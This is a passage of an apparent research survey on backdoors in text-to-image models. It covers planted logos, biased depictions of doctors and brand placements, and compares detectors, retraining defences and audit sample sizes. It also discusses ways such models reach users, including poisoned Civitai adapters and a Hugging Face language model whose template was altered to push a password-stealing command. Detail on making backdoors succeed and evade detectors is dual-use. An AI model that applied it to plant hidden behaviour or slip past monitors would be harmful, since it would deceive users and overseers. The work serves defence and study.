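| Invented logo, no trigger | 10.5% | 100% | 10.5 points, if the clean rate is zero | 105,000 |
| Brand for "burger", "coffee" or "drink" | 88% | 1% | 74 points | 7,400 |
| Dark-skinned doctor, one word only | 31% to 34% | 1% | 19 points | 1,900 |
| Tesla logo for "electric car" | 94% | 0.1% | At most 94 points | At most 940 |
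| Dark-skinned doctor, both words | 81% | 0.1% | 63 points | 630 |

The attack with the lowest success rate produces by far the most additional images, and the one with the highest success rate produces the second fewest. Judge errors have little effect on this order. Using BLIP's captions would roughly halve the figure for the food and drink brands, but a tenfold error in an assumed frequency changes the result tenfold. Better data on what people type would therefore improve these estimates more than a better judge.

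An attacker doesn't necessarily gain more by producing more images. An advertiser may value a Tesla logo on an electric car more than an unknown logo on a clock tower, and an attacker who wants violent images may need only a handful.

### A shared benchmark that leaves out the payoffs

Standard tests would remove many of these obstacles. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined nine attacks and four defences in one framework, *BackdoorDM*, which they describe as the first comprehensive benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models. The attacks include Rickrolling and BadT2I, but several of the nine target generators that take no text prompt.

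The benchmark sorts attacks by whether they force a fixed image, add a patch, add an object, replace an object or change the style. None of these five categories is demographic bias, harmful content or advertising. Adding an object comes closest to inserting a logo, and Lin and colleagues had to adapt existing attacks for that category because the ones they collected didn't cover it. A backdoor that sets the skin colour of a doctor in the picture fits none of the five well, since it neither replaces the doctor nor changes the style. Their general formula for attacks could still describe it as a backdoor that acts as if the user had added a few words to the prompt.

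Several of the benchmark's measures would be useful for the practical goals. GPT-4o judges whether the target appeared and, for some attacks, whether the image still matched the rest of the prompt, which Lin and colleagues call the preservation success rate. That second measure would have counted a picture of a McDonald's sign without a burger as a failure, while Vice and colleagues' robustness measure counts it as a success. The benchmark also calculates a CLIP score against the attacker's target instead of the user's prompt. This score could in principle detect a planted skin colour, but only if the tester already knows which feature to look for.

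The benchmark's main list of measures doesn't include how often a clean model, one without a backdoor, produces the target image. This matters little for the existing categories, because a clean model asked for a dog almost never draws a cat. It would matter a lot if somebody added white doctors or cola logos as targets, since clean models already produce both.

### What a sound test should report

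A sound test would run the same prompts through the clean and the altered model, have the same judge score both sets of images, and report the clean model's rate beside the success rate. Naseh and colleagues did this and also tested each trigger word alone, which makes their experiment the easiest to interpret of those in the first table. Tests with related words such as "nurse" or "physician" would show how far the effect spreads beyond the trigger.

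The number of prompts matters more than the number of images. In the worst case, with both rates near 50% and one image per prompt from each model, estimating the lift to within five points takes about 770 prompts. The prompts should come from real users where possible, and none should come from the process that produced the training captions. The report should give the interval for the lift, calculated with the prompt, rather than the image, as the unit.

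People should check a random sample of the judge's answers without knowing which model made each image. The sample has to include images the judge rejected and images from the clean model, so that misses and false alarms can be reported separately for each model. For advertising and propaganda, the test should also count the images that both show the planted feature and match the whole prompt.

Training results vary from one attempt to the next. In Naseh and colleagues' automated procedure, an attempt fails if the bias stays below a set level, but their main table gives only one success rate for each backdoor, with no spread across repeated attempts. Researchers should train the same backdoor several times, report failures as well as successes, and measure the final rate on prompts that weren't used to choose the model. Estimating total exposure also requires the share of real prompts that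 contain the trigger, with a source for that figure.

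## Whether inspection or retraining finds and removes these backdoors

Most published detectors check one prompt at a time for a trigger. They can be very accurate when the trigger replaces the whole picture. Researchers have almost never tested them on planted biases, violent images or advertisements, so their usefulness against these more practical attacks is mostly inferred.

### Two detectors that expect the trigger to take over

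T2IShield, a detector from 2024, examines the attention weights that link each word to regions of the picture. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, describe the idea behind it. In an ordinary prompt, each word mostly affects its own part of the picture, so the words have different attention maps. A trigger that dominates the picture pulls the other words' maps towards its own. In simplified form, one version of T2IShield calculates

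$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M_i-\bar M\rVert$$

Here $M_i$ is the attention map of token $i$, $\bar M$ is the average map, and $L$ is the number of tokens. A low $F$ means the maps look alike, which makes the prompt suspicious. A second version compares the maps in more detail by measuring how they vary together.

UFID, published in 2025, needs only the generated images. It makes several altered versions of a prompt, generates an image from each, and calculates how similar the images are on average:

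$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{sim}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the images and $\text{sim}$ measures similarity. A normal generator produces a different image when the prompt changes. If a trigger forces the same image whatever the other words are, $D$ stays high. The method takes a lot of computation for a busy service because it typically generates four images to check one prompt.

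Jiang and colleagues tried both detectors on their attack that splits the backdoor between the text encoder and the diffusion model. They reported F1 scores, which combine missed triggers and false alarms:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of triggered prompts the detector caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms, and $FN$ the number of triggered prompts it missed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the detectors scored between 87 and 98 when the trigger produced a fixed picture, but between 14 and 17 when it produced images in the style of Van Gogh.

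The second result is worse than it may look, because a detector that flagged every prompt would score 67 if half the test prompts contained the trigger. A score of 14 to 17 would then mean that the detector caught fewer than one in five triggered prompts, and only about 8% to 10% if it rarely raised false alarms.

The difference follows from what each detector measures. When a backdoor produces a fixed picture, the rest of the prompt has no effect, so the other words lose their separate regions and changing them doesn't change the image. A backdoor that adds a style leaves the content alone. "A dog on a bench" in the style of Van Gogh still has a dog and a bench, each word still has its own region, and replacing "dog" with "horse" in the prompt still produces a horse.

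With a planted skin colour or logo, as with the style, the picture still follows the prompt, so the two detectors would probably miss most of these backdoors too. Jiang and colleagues' comparison did not include them. The detectors might catch or miss a backdoor that produces a violent scene, depending on how much the pictures vary.

Tests in *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) support this inference. When a trigger replaced the whole picture, UFID classified 92% of prompts correctly. When a trigger only added a patch, UFID classified 51% to 59% correctly, and T2IShield did no better than chance, at about 50%. The researchers attribute this to the rest of the picture staying varied, which would also be true of a picture with a small logo.

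### Three detectors from 2026

Newer detectors use signals from inside the generation process and don't require the trigger to dominate the picture. Temporal noise consistency, which Wang and colleagues published in February, compares the noise that the network predicts at one step with its prediction at the next:

$$\text{TNC}_t=\text{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}),\qquad \text{suspicious if}\quad \text{TNC}_t>\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$$

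Here $\text{MSE}$ is the mean squared difference, $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the predicted noise at step $t$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and standard deviation over 500 ordinary prompts. The factor $k_t$ sets how much variation the detector tolerates. Predictions normally change smoothly, but a trigger tends to cause a jump as it diverts the image towards the attacker's target. An outside auditor can use the method without seeing the model's weights if the company supplies a log of the predictions.

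Wang and colleagues tested a detector on five attacks, whose triggers added a patch, replaced the whole picture or swapped a dog for something else. The detector classified 86.1% of prompts correctly on average, compared with 75.1% for the best older method. Its accuracy was high on patches and whole pictures but only about 75% on the two object swaps, and it fell to about 67% on swaps in the larger Stable Diffusion XL. The researchers also trained a backdoor to look normal to the detector, which made detection less accurate but badly damaged the images from all prompts.

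In April, Li and colleagues took a more active approach. Their detector multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ and measures how much the result changes:

$$R^{\lambda}=\text{softmax}\left(\lambda\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad D(\lambda)=\text{MSE}(R^{\lambda},R^{1})$$

Raising $\lambda$ makes the most relevant words count for more, while lowering it spreads influence more evenly across the words. When $\lambda$ is close to 1, $D(\lambda)$ is approximately $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$, where $\Gamma$ describes how sensitive the model is to changes in $\lambda$. If the average $\Gamma$ differs between triggered and ordinary prompts, the detector can in principle separate them. The mathematical argument assumes this difference, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

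The detector learns what normal responses look like from 1,000 ordinary prompts and flags any prompt that falls too far outside that range. Li and colleagues tested it on five attack methods, and none of the targets they describe involves bias, harm or advertising. Its accuracy was about 97% or higher on three of the methods and about 65% on the other two, for an average of 84.8%.

One of the detector's weak results was on IBA, an attack whose trigger is the grammatical structure of a sentence. The detector's AUROC was 92.9, meaning that it rated a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one 92.9% of the time. But its accuracy was only 64.9%, so the cut-off between normal and suspicious was evidently in the wrong place. A defender who has never seen a triggered prompt has no obvious way to correct the cut-off.

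The method also appears to depend heavily on its settings. Training it on 1,200 ordinary prompts instead of 1,000 lowered the average AUROC from 95.1 to 44.5, which is worse than chance, while training it on 1,500 gave 70.1. Adding ordinary prompts should not normally lower the score this much, so the 95.1 may be largely due to a lucky choice of settings.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, from September, reports the best figures. Its detector summarises the attention weights, the unfinished image and the predicted noise at each step as a vector $r_t$. A small network, trained on ordinary prompts, then predicts the next vector, and the detector measures the error:

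$$E_t=\frac{1}{d}\lVert r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat r_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $d$ is the length of the vector. The detector averages the errors over short runs of steps and flags a prompt if any of these averages is too high. It can then replace each word of a flagged prompt with a word that carries little meaning, such as "the" or "with", to find which replacement makes the prompt look normal again. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this identified every word of a two-word trigger 98.5% of the time.

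The table gives the share of prompts that each detector classified correctly. Half the prompts in each test contained a trigger. The February and April results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the September results are for version 1.5.

| Attack | Noise consistency (February) | Attention scaling (April) | Normal dynamics (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 91.2% to 93.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
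| VillanDiffusion | 96.2% | 96.9% | Not tested |
| Rickrolling | Not tested | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| EvilEdit | 74.4% | 65.1% | 98.5% |
| Personalization with DreamBooth | 74.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| IBA | Not tested | 64.9% | Not tested |
| MasqLoRA | Not tested | Not tested | 98.2% |
| STEBA | Not tested | Not tested | 96.8% |

The September detector also classified 91.2% of prompts correctly on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different internal design. The paper does not report testing it on backdoors with biased, harmful or commercial targets.

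### Old detectors with new scores

EvilEdit edits a model so that a phrase such as "beautiful dog" produces an image of a zebra. Against this attack, the September detector seems to beat the April one by 33 points, but the older detectors also did much better in the September tests. NaviT2I, which measures how the network's activity changes when a word is hidden, shows the same jump.

| Older detector | Attack | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* |
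|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | BadT2I | 50% to 52% | 64% to 97% | 85% |
| T2IShield | EvilEdit | 49% to 51% | 42% to 50% | 85% |
| UFID | BadT2I | 51% to 59% | 50% | 72% |
| NaviT2I | EvilEdit | 63% | 61% | 95% |

The ranges cover different versions of a detector or of its trigger. The three teams used different prompts and models, and they may have set the older detectors' cut-offs differently. Whatever the cause, an attack with the same name can be harder to detect in one study than in another. The September detector beat NaviT2I by less than four points on EvilEdit in the same test, which is a fairer measure of progress than the 33-point gap between papers.

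The EvilEdit tests in the February and April papers also don't show how often a detector would flag prompts about an ordinary dog or cat, which matters when triggers are made of common words. Wang and colleagues compared prompts containing "beautiful dog" with prompts that had no dog in them, and Li and colleagues compared "beautiful cat" with captions chosen at random. A detector for the backdoor triggered by "doctor" and "reading" together would have to distinguish doctors who are reading from all other doctors.

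### Would the newer detectors notice a bias or a logo?

The theory behind the September detector suggests that it may miss backdoors that alter the generation process only slightly. Suppose its predictions for normal images are wrong by at most $\eta$, and a backdoor shifts one step of the process by $\delta$. The error on a triggered prompt is then at least $\lVert\delta\rVert-\eta$, so detection is guaranteed only if $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is more than twice $\eta$. Replacing a dog with a zebra presumably requires a large shift, but changing a doctor's skin colour may require only a small one, because a clean model already draws dark-skinned doctors in 18% of images for the same prompts. A clean model could have produced any one of the biased images, and only their frequency is abnormal.

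Small changes could still leave traces in the attention weights or the predicted noise. Testing this would require running these detectors on the backdoors involving doctors, presidents and brands.

The silent logo poses a more basic problem for all three detectors because they establish what is normal by running ordinary prompts through the suspect model. The logo needs no trigger, so if the model puts it in 10% of all its images, it becomes part of that baseline. A very common trigger would cause a milder version of the same problem, since some of the supposedly clean prompts would contain it.

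Triggers are also much rarer in practice than in tests where half the prompts contain one. Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts contain a trigger, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of both triggered and ordinary prompts. It catches 990 triggered prompts but also flags 9,990 ordinary ones, so about 91% of its alarms are false. Blocking every flagged prompt would annoy many users for little benefit. A company could instead look for words that appear unusually often among the flagged prompts, because false alarms should be spread over many subjects while real ones share a trigger.

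### Retraining on clean pictures

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to fine-tune the suspect model on clean data. Naseh and colleagues tried this on their word-pair backdoors, and it weakened the bias but did not eliminate it. *AutoDebias* cites the result as a reason for developing a more targeted method.

The rarity of the word pairs probably explains much of this. Captions with both "doctor" and "reading" are so rare in LAION-400M that a random sample of 100,000 pictures would most likely contain none, so the model could train on the whole sample without seeing a normal picture of a doctor with a book. Clean data should work much better against a logo that needs no trigger, because every picture without the logo would train the model not to add it, but neither paper tested that case.

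Wang and colleagues studied a more favourable situation, in which the defender has already caught one triggered prompt. A language model expands it into 100 longer prompts that keep the original wording, so the trigger stays in even if nobody knows which words it consists of. A separate clean model then draws a normal picture for each prompt. The suspect model trains on these pictures with the loss

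$$L=\left\lVert \hat\epsilon_\theta(x^{\text{ref}}_t,t,c)-\epsilon\right\rVert_2^2+\lambda\cos\big(\hat\epsilon_\theta(x^{\text{ref}}_t,t,c),\,\hat\epsilon_\theta(x^{\text{bad}}_t,t,c)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the triggered prompt, $x^{\text{ref}}_t$ is a noisy version of the clean model's picture, and $x^{\text{bad}}_t$ is a noisy version of the suspect model's picture. The first term is the usual denoising loss. The second, with weight $\lambda$, makes the model treat the two pictures differently, which disrupts how it generates the attacker's target. Training covers only the part of the generation process that the detector flagged.

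| Planted behaviour | Success rate before repair | After training on clean pictures alone | After the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, triggered by an invisible character | 100% | 43.9% | 0% |
| Patch, triggered by a sentence | 100% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Dog becomes a zebra | 46.8% | 18.7% | 4% |
| Dog becomes a particular toy | 92.9% | 39.6% | 2% |

Retraining on clean pictures alone left the backdoors with an average success rate of 39.2%, even though every caption contained the trigger. The training was short, about three minutes for the full method, and a longer run would probably have weakened the backdoors further. With the second term, the average fell to 1.5%, and the quality of images from ordinary prompts hardly changed.

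The experiment also shows why a defender can't simply erase the trigger from the model's vocabulary. An existing method that does this reduced the average success rate to 23.2%, but it roughly doubled the FID (lower is better) on ordinary prompts. This damage occurred even though the trigger was an invisible character, which the model should be able to lose without harm. Erasing "burger" or "doctor" would leave a generator that can't draw burgers or doctors. Retraining on normal pictures of the same subject avoids this problem.

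The repair could in principle work for a racial bias or a brand, but someone would first have to find a prompt that activates the backdoor, and one picture of a white doctor or a Tesla doesn't reveal one. The clean model that supplies the normal pictures also has biases, so at best the repaired model would produce such images as often as the clean model does.

### Replacing the planted feature with alternatives

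The defence in *AutoDebias* targets planted bias. It generates a few images from a suspicious prompt, then uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can interpret pictures, to identify features that appear unusually often and generate alternatives, such as a surgical cap if all the doctors are wearing bandanas. The system then fine-tunes the generator, using CLIP to reward the alternatives and penalise the suspicious feature. A further loss term keeps the new images close to the old ones.

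*AutoDebias* tested its defence on 17 models with biases planted using the word-pair method of Naseh and colleagues. The planted features included mohawks, cowboy hats, tattoos and a Nike T-shirt, as well as the usual demographic categories. It is the only defence covered here that was tested on both social bias and advertising. The paper reports that the defence identified the planted features with 91.6% accuracy and cut the attack's success rate from 90% to a negligible level.

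The 91.6% measures how well the system recognises an obvious bias, because people selected test images that showed only the planted bias and discarded ambiguous ones. A real auditor would have a mixture of affected and unaffected images and wouldn't know which prompts to try. Auditors don't need to know the planted feature to use the method, but they do need prompts that contain the trigger.

It also reacts only to very strong biases. It scores the severity of a feature $a$ as

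$$\text{Severity}=\frac{\text{images showing }a}{\text{all images}}-P_{\text{expected}}(a)$$

and acts when the result is above 0.6. If the expected share equals the clean rate, severity is simply the lift. Of Naseh and colleagues' six backdoors, only the dark-skinned doctor had a lift above 60 points on varied prompts. A lower cut-off would catch more of the others but would need more images to keep false alarms down.

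The removal step could also overcorrect. Its stated aim is to make the unwanted feature as rare as possible, which is reasonable for a red tie that nobody asked for. For the dark-skinned doctors, however, this could push their share below the 18% that a clean model draws, replacing the attacker's bias with the opposite one. For skin colour, sex and age, a repair should aim for a chosen share, such as the clean rate, instead of zero.

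Open-ended searches for bias can fail earlier than this. Naseh and colleagues had difficulty finding the planted biases with OpenBias, a tool that has a language model suggest possible biases from captions and then checks images for them. For a picture of a president, such a tool is likely to suggest sex and age but much less likely to suggest a yellow wall.

### Looking at training pictures together

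An inspector who compares many training pictures is more likely to notice a recurring logo. This check is most likely to catch the silent logo attack, which needs many altered pictures. If a quarter of a dataset contains the logo, a random sample of 20 pictures has a 91% chance of including at least three with it. If only 5% contain it, as in a version with a trigger phrase, the chance falls to about 8%, but a sample of 100 raises it to 88%.

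A computer can compare every pair of pictures in the collection. A dataset of 3,000 pictures has about 4.5 million pairs, which is manageable if a program first turns the logo-like regions of each picture into vectors. The program would then search for a group of similar shapes in pictures whose captions have nothing in common, without anyone having to identify the logo in advance. It could still miss a logo whose appearance changes a lot between pictures, and it would need to ignore harmless repeated marks such as a photographer's watermark.

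A planted bias has no fixed visual pattern to search for, so the inspector has to compare pictures grouped by the words in their captions. For each pair of words that appears together often enough, a judge model could record features of the pictures such as skin colour, sex and clothing, and the inspector could compare them with those in pictures whose captions contain only one of the words. This is easier than searching a finished model for a trigger, because the inspector can list the pairs that occur in the dataset. A dataset with 400 pictures of doctors reading is already unusual, because that pair is rare in web captions.

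These checks help people who are about to train a model. Those who download a finished model rarely have its training images, and an attacker who publishes a dataset with the model can leave out the poisoned ones.

### How many images an audit needs

The remaining option is to generate images from ordinary prompts and count what appears in them. For a logo that no clean model would draw, the number of images needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

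$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

where $p$ is the success rate. The silent logo appeared in 10.5% of images when a quarter of the training pictures contained it, so 28 images would be enough. But one unfamiliar logo on a backpack means nothing to a viewer. The auditor would need about 58 images for a 95% chance of seeing it three times, which might be enough to raise suspicion.

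Most planted features also appear in a clean model's images, so the auditor has to compare the two models. For an 80% chance of detecting a lift at the usual 5% significance level, the number of images needed from each model is roughly

$$n=\frac{7.85\,\big[s(1-s)+c(1-c)\big]}{(s-c)^2}$$

where $s$ is the suspect model's rate and $c$ is the clean rate, both as fractions.

| Lift | Clean rate 1% | Clean rate 20% | Clean rate 50% |
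|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 210 | 1,090 | 1,560 |
| 10 points | 85 | 290 | 385 |
| 20 points | 35 | 80 | 90 |
| 40 points | 13 | 20 | 17 |

These figures assume one image per prompt, and those below about 30 are only a rough guide. Detecting a lift half as large takes roughly two and a half to five times as many images, depending on the clean rate and the size of the lift. Even so, an auditor who used prompts containing the trigger and knew which feature to count would detect most of the measured backdoors with a few hundred images from each model.

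An auditor who samples prompts of every kind would need an impractical number of images. If one prompt in a thousand contains both "doctor" and "reading", the 62.6-point increase raises the share of dark-skinned people across all images by only about 0.06 points. If that share is normally 10%, the auditor would need about 3.6 million images from each model to detect the change. Testing many separate subjects is therefore a better way to find a rare trigger than enlarging a random sample.

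Suppose an auditor tests 1,500 common words one at a time and wants to detect any rise of 20 percentage points over a clean rate of 20%. Testing so many words requires a stricter significance level to avoid many false alarms, which roughly triples the images needed per word, from 80 to 240 or 250. The auditor would need about 370,000 images from each model, which is realistic for a large company but not for a hobbyist.

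Such an audit never deliberately tries two trigger words together, so it would rely on backdoors leaking when only one trigger word is present. Of Naseh and colleagues' six backdoors, only the dark-skinned doctor and the female professor leaked by more than 20 points in this way, so the audit would probably find those two and miss the other four. It would find those two only if the judge model recorded skin colour and sex for every word on the list, including "reading" and "cinematic".

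## Whether a poisoned model would reach people and influence them

Most people who download an image generator cannot run an audit that requires hundreds of thousands of images, so a poisoned model could go unnoticed for a long time. But the attacker gains only if the model reaches people who type the trigger. For advertising and propaganda, the images must also change what those people think or buy.

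### Five ways to reach an audience

| Route | What the attacker needs | Who sees the images | Payoff it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model or adapter on a sharing site | An account and a model to alter | People who download it, and anyone they show the images to | Advertising or propaganda |
| Shared dataset | Pictures to alter, but no access to anyone's model | Users of models that other people train on it | Advertising to a small group |
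| Images left for web crawlers | Pictures on sites that crawlers visit | Possibly the users of a major generator | Propaganda, if it works at all |
| Insider | A job or contract with access to the model | Every user of the service | Sabotage |
| The provider itself | Nothing it doesn't already have | Every user of the service | Paid product placement |

The payoffs in the last column are a judgement, since no study has compared the routes.

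An adapter is probably the easiest thing to distribute, because it is a small file that people load onto a generator they already trust. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single popular adapter on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, can collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads. Becoming that popular is hard, though. *Customization under Fire* cites an estimate that 868,069 adapters are trained on Civitai each month, so most of them must attract very little attention.

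Users choose adapters by their preview pictures, descriptions and ratings. The sites that host them check much the same things and generally lack tools for finding malicious behaviour in the weights. *Customization under Fire* tested poisoned adapters on Civitai and the Chinese site Liblib. The attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time, and neither site detected them. In one version, an everyday word triggered the attacker's message, such as a politician's face in heroic pictures. In another, harmful images appeared only when the attacker used a secret key.

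The poisoned behaviour also persisted when the researchers merged an adapter with other models more than five times, so people who share their own mixtures of adapters could spread it without knowing. Adapters spread it better than generated pictures do, since the silent logo became rarer when a second model learned it from the first one's images.

Poisoning an adapter is harder than it sounds, because an adapter has few weights and the trigger often resembles an ordinary prompt. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, "a car" has to produce a car while "a cool car" produces a cat. An adapter trained in the usual way on poisoned pictures did this only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers then added a term to the loss:

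$$L_{\text{con}}=(1-s_p)^2+(1+s_n)^2$$

Here $s_p$ is the similarity between the encodings of the trigger and the attacker's target, and $s_n$ is the similarity between the encodings of the trigger and the ordinary subject. The loss falls as the encoding of "cool car" moves towards that of "cat" and away from that of "car". With this term and extra weight on the early steps of image generation, the success rate rose to 99.8%, and to 99.6% on Stable Diffusion XL. Replacing a car with a cat would not serve advertising or political propaganda, which Lyu and colleagues name as possible goals.

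*Silent Branding Attack* points out that an attacker who poisons a dataset doesn't need access to anyone's model. But a poisoned dataset usually has a small audience, as in the tarot card example.

Poisoned pictures left on the web could in principle reach a much larger generator. An attacker could also buy lapsed web addresses that a dataset already lists and put poisoned pictures there. Carlini and colleagues estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that someone could have replaced 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M this way for $60. That is about 40,000 pictures, a hundred times the 400 that produced the bias for "doctor" and "reading". But the attacker can't choose when the next training run takes place or which pictures the company filters out, and no experiment has trained a generator of commercial size on data poisoned this way.

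An employee or contractor who can alter a large service's model reaches all its users at once. But the company has records of who changed what, so this is a risky way to run a long advertising campaign. It makes more sense for sabotage by someone with a grudge.

The provider has the widest reach and the least need to backdoor the model itself, because it can rewrite prompts on its own servers, as the imaginary Y-Tech does for burgers. Providers have already made similar changes for other reasons. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that it had altered DALL-E 2 to draw more diverse people when a prompt didn't specify race or gender. Google attempted something similar with Gemini and had to suspend its pictures of people in February 2024, after users posted historically absurd results. Both cases show that a provider can change who appears in pictures for millions of users, though neither company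 was hiding a paid message. The Gemini case also shows that users can quickly notice when a picture contradicts their prompt.

### What attackers have put on sharing sites so far

As of 29 November 2026, a search of news and security reports had found no confirmed case of a model on Hugging Face, Civitai or any other sharing site with a backdoor planted to change its images. The confirmed attacks involve malicious code, which harms the computer that runs it and doesn't affect the images the model produces.

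The case with the largest reported number of downloads is from May 2026. Attackers copied the description of Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI had just released, and published a fake version on Hugging Face containing a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The security company HiddenLayer found it on 7 May, according to its report *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the fake version reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated these numbers to make the model look trustworthy, so the number of victims is unknown.

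Another case from the same month looks more like an attack on image generators. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) found files on Hugging Face with names typical of LoRA adapters. Loading them ran hidden commands that searched the computer for sensitive files and contacted an outside server. Hugging Face had flagged the files as unsafe, but anyone could still download them. In *Hugging Face*, heise online describes models discovered earlier that gave attackers remote control of a victim's computer.

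Something closer to a planted behaviour was found among language models in November 2026. According to the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), the security specialist Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the campaign he studied most closely, a hidden instruction made the model begin every answer with a command that installed a password-stealing program if the user ran it. The attackers had changed the model's conversation template, so they didn't need to train the behaviour into its weights.

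The figure of five in 3.27 million is almost no evidence about image backdoors, because the checking tool that Düzgün released looks for hidden programs and suspicious instructions without running the model. A generator that adds a logo to every burger contains neither. Its weights are ordinary numbers, so somebody has to generate pictures and examine them to find the problem.

The lack of confirmed cases has two plausible explanations. Attackers may not have bothered, since stolen passwords and wallets bring in money at once, while a planted logo pays only if a brand is willing to take the risk. Or someone may have poisoned a model, and the people who noticed blamed the training data. The first explanation seems more likely for advertising by outsiders, who would have to find a paying client and prove that the logo was reaching people. It is less convincing for propaganda, where the attacker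 may not need that proof.

The distinction between malicious code and planted images may also not always hold. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model's source code that shifts the encoded prompt towards nudity or violence under a condition the attacker chose. The researchers built it for Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1. A scanner could in principle find this change because the code is readable.

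Users normally have to give permission before a downloaded model can run its own code. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws that bypassed this safeguard in Diffusers, a standard software library for running image generators. The developers fixed them in May 2026. The library had more than 8.1 million downloads in July, so another such flaw could expose many people to both kinds of attack.

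### Older attacks on newer diffusion models

A backdoor that works only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would reach a shrinking audience. Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested how well several methods, including their own, carry over to other models, using backdoors that replace one object, such as a dog, with another. Their method trains only small adapters for the text encoders.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 |
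|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Adapters for the text encoders | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 46% | Not tested |
| Personalization | 92% | 6% | Not tested |

The methods that alter the text encoder worked about as well on the newer models, while the other two did much worse on Stable Diffusion XL. The test setup may partly explain this drop, because the paper lists the same number of trained weights for those two methods on both models, although the denoising network of Stable Diffusion XL is about three times as large. Adapting the older methods more carefully might give better results. Each rate for the first two models also comes from a single target.

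For the other goals on Stable Diffusion 3, the adapters did about as well as fully altering the text encoders. The study didn't test adding a brand or a demographic bias, but a logo on a cup or a skin colour should be no harder to add than a style, since the attacker can describe either in a few words.

People who share models also keep modifying them, and each change could weaken an earlier backdoor. *Awakening the Hydra* tests this by having eight attackers alter the same copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another. Each attacker plants a different set of swaps, such as turning sunglasses into a sandwich. The table compares human judgments of the results for 50 swaps in total and for 500.

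| Method | Success rate, 50 swaps | Success rate, 500 swaps | Ordinary prompts drawn correctly, 50 swaps | Ordinary prompts drawn correctly, 500 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Nightshade | 81.8% | 86.7% | 83.2% | 59.1% |
| Rickrolling | 74.2% | 62.7% | 91.3% | 80.8% |
| BAGM | 67.5% | 58.6% | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| EvilEdit | 78.3% | 25.8% | 60.1% | 22.4% |

With the older methods, a model carrying 500 swaps fails on so many ordinary prompts that people would stop using it. Hydra avoids this by searching for triggers that interfere with each other as little as possible and training the model to treat each trigger separately. The EvilEdit figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports identical figures for three different sets of test prompts.

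Hydra's backdoors also survived later attacks on the same model. Their success rate fell from 98.8% to 89.2% after the researchers applied five other attacks. In a separate test on newer models, it was 96.6% for Stable Diffusion XL and 94.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Hydra's triggers are rare words that an unsuspecting user won't type. It is unclear whether a backdoor triggered by a common word like "burger" would survive fine-tuning as well. Later users are much more likely to fine-tune the model on pictures of burgers than on a rare string, and each picture of a normal burger would weaken the association between the word and the attacker's image.

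### Generators that don't use diffusion

Some newer generators draw a picture in much the way that a language model writes a sentence. They represent the picture as a long series of tokens and predict one token at a time, each from those before it:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token and $n$ is the number of tokens in the picture. Such models are called autoregressive. They affect how many people a poisoned model could reach, because OpenAI described the image generator it built into ChatGPT in 2025 as autoregressive, and far more people use ChatGPT than download Stable Diffusion.

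In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) claim the first backdoor attack on this kind of generator. Huang, Jin and colleagues had already tested their planted mood on MUSE, another generator that doesn't use diffusion but fills in image tokens in a different way.

The team attacked two open models, Liquid and Janus-Pro. In one version of the attack, they poisoned 100 of the 10,000 pictures used for fine-tuning. In the other, they had access to the model and trained an altered copy to respond to the trigger as a clean copy would respond to the attacker's wording. The table shows the results for triggers that are ordinary words, as judged by Gemini and then by people.

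| Trigger and target | Route | Liquid: Gemini | Liquid: people | Janus-Pro: Gemini | Janus-Pro: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "proud", rainbow flag | Poisoned data | 61.6% | 67.7% | 86.0% | 67.0% |
| "freedom", anarchy symbol | Poisoned data | 58.5% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 61.3% |
| "smart", pear logo | Poisoned data | 34.4% | 40.6% | 40.4% | 38.7% |
| "proud", rainbow flag | Altered model | 58.4% | 66.8% | 40.6% | 37.7% |
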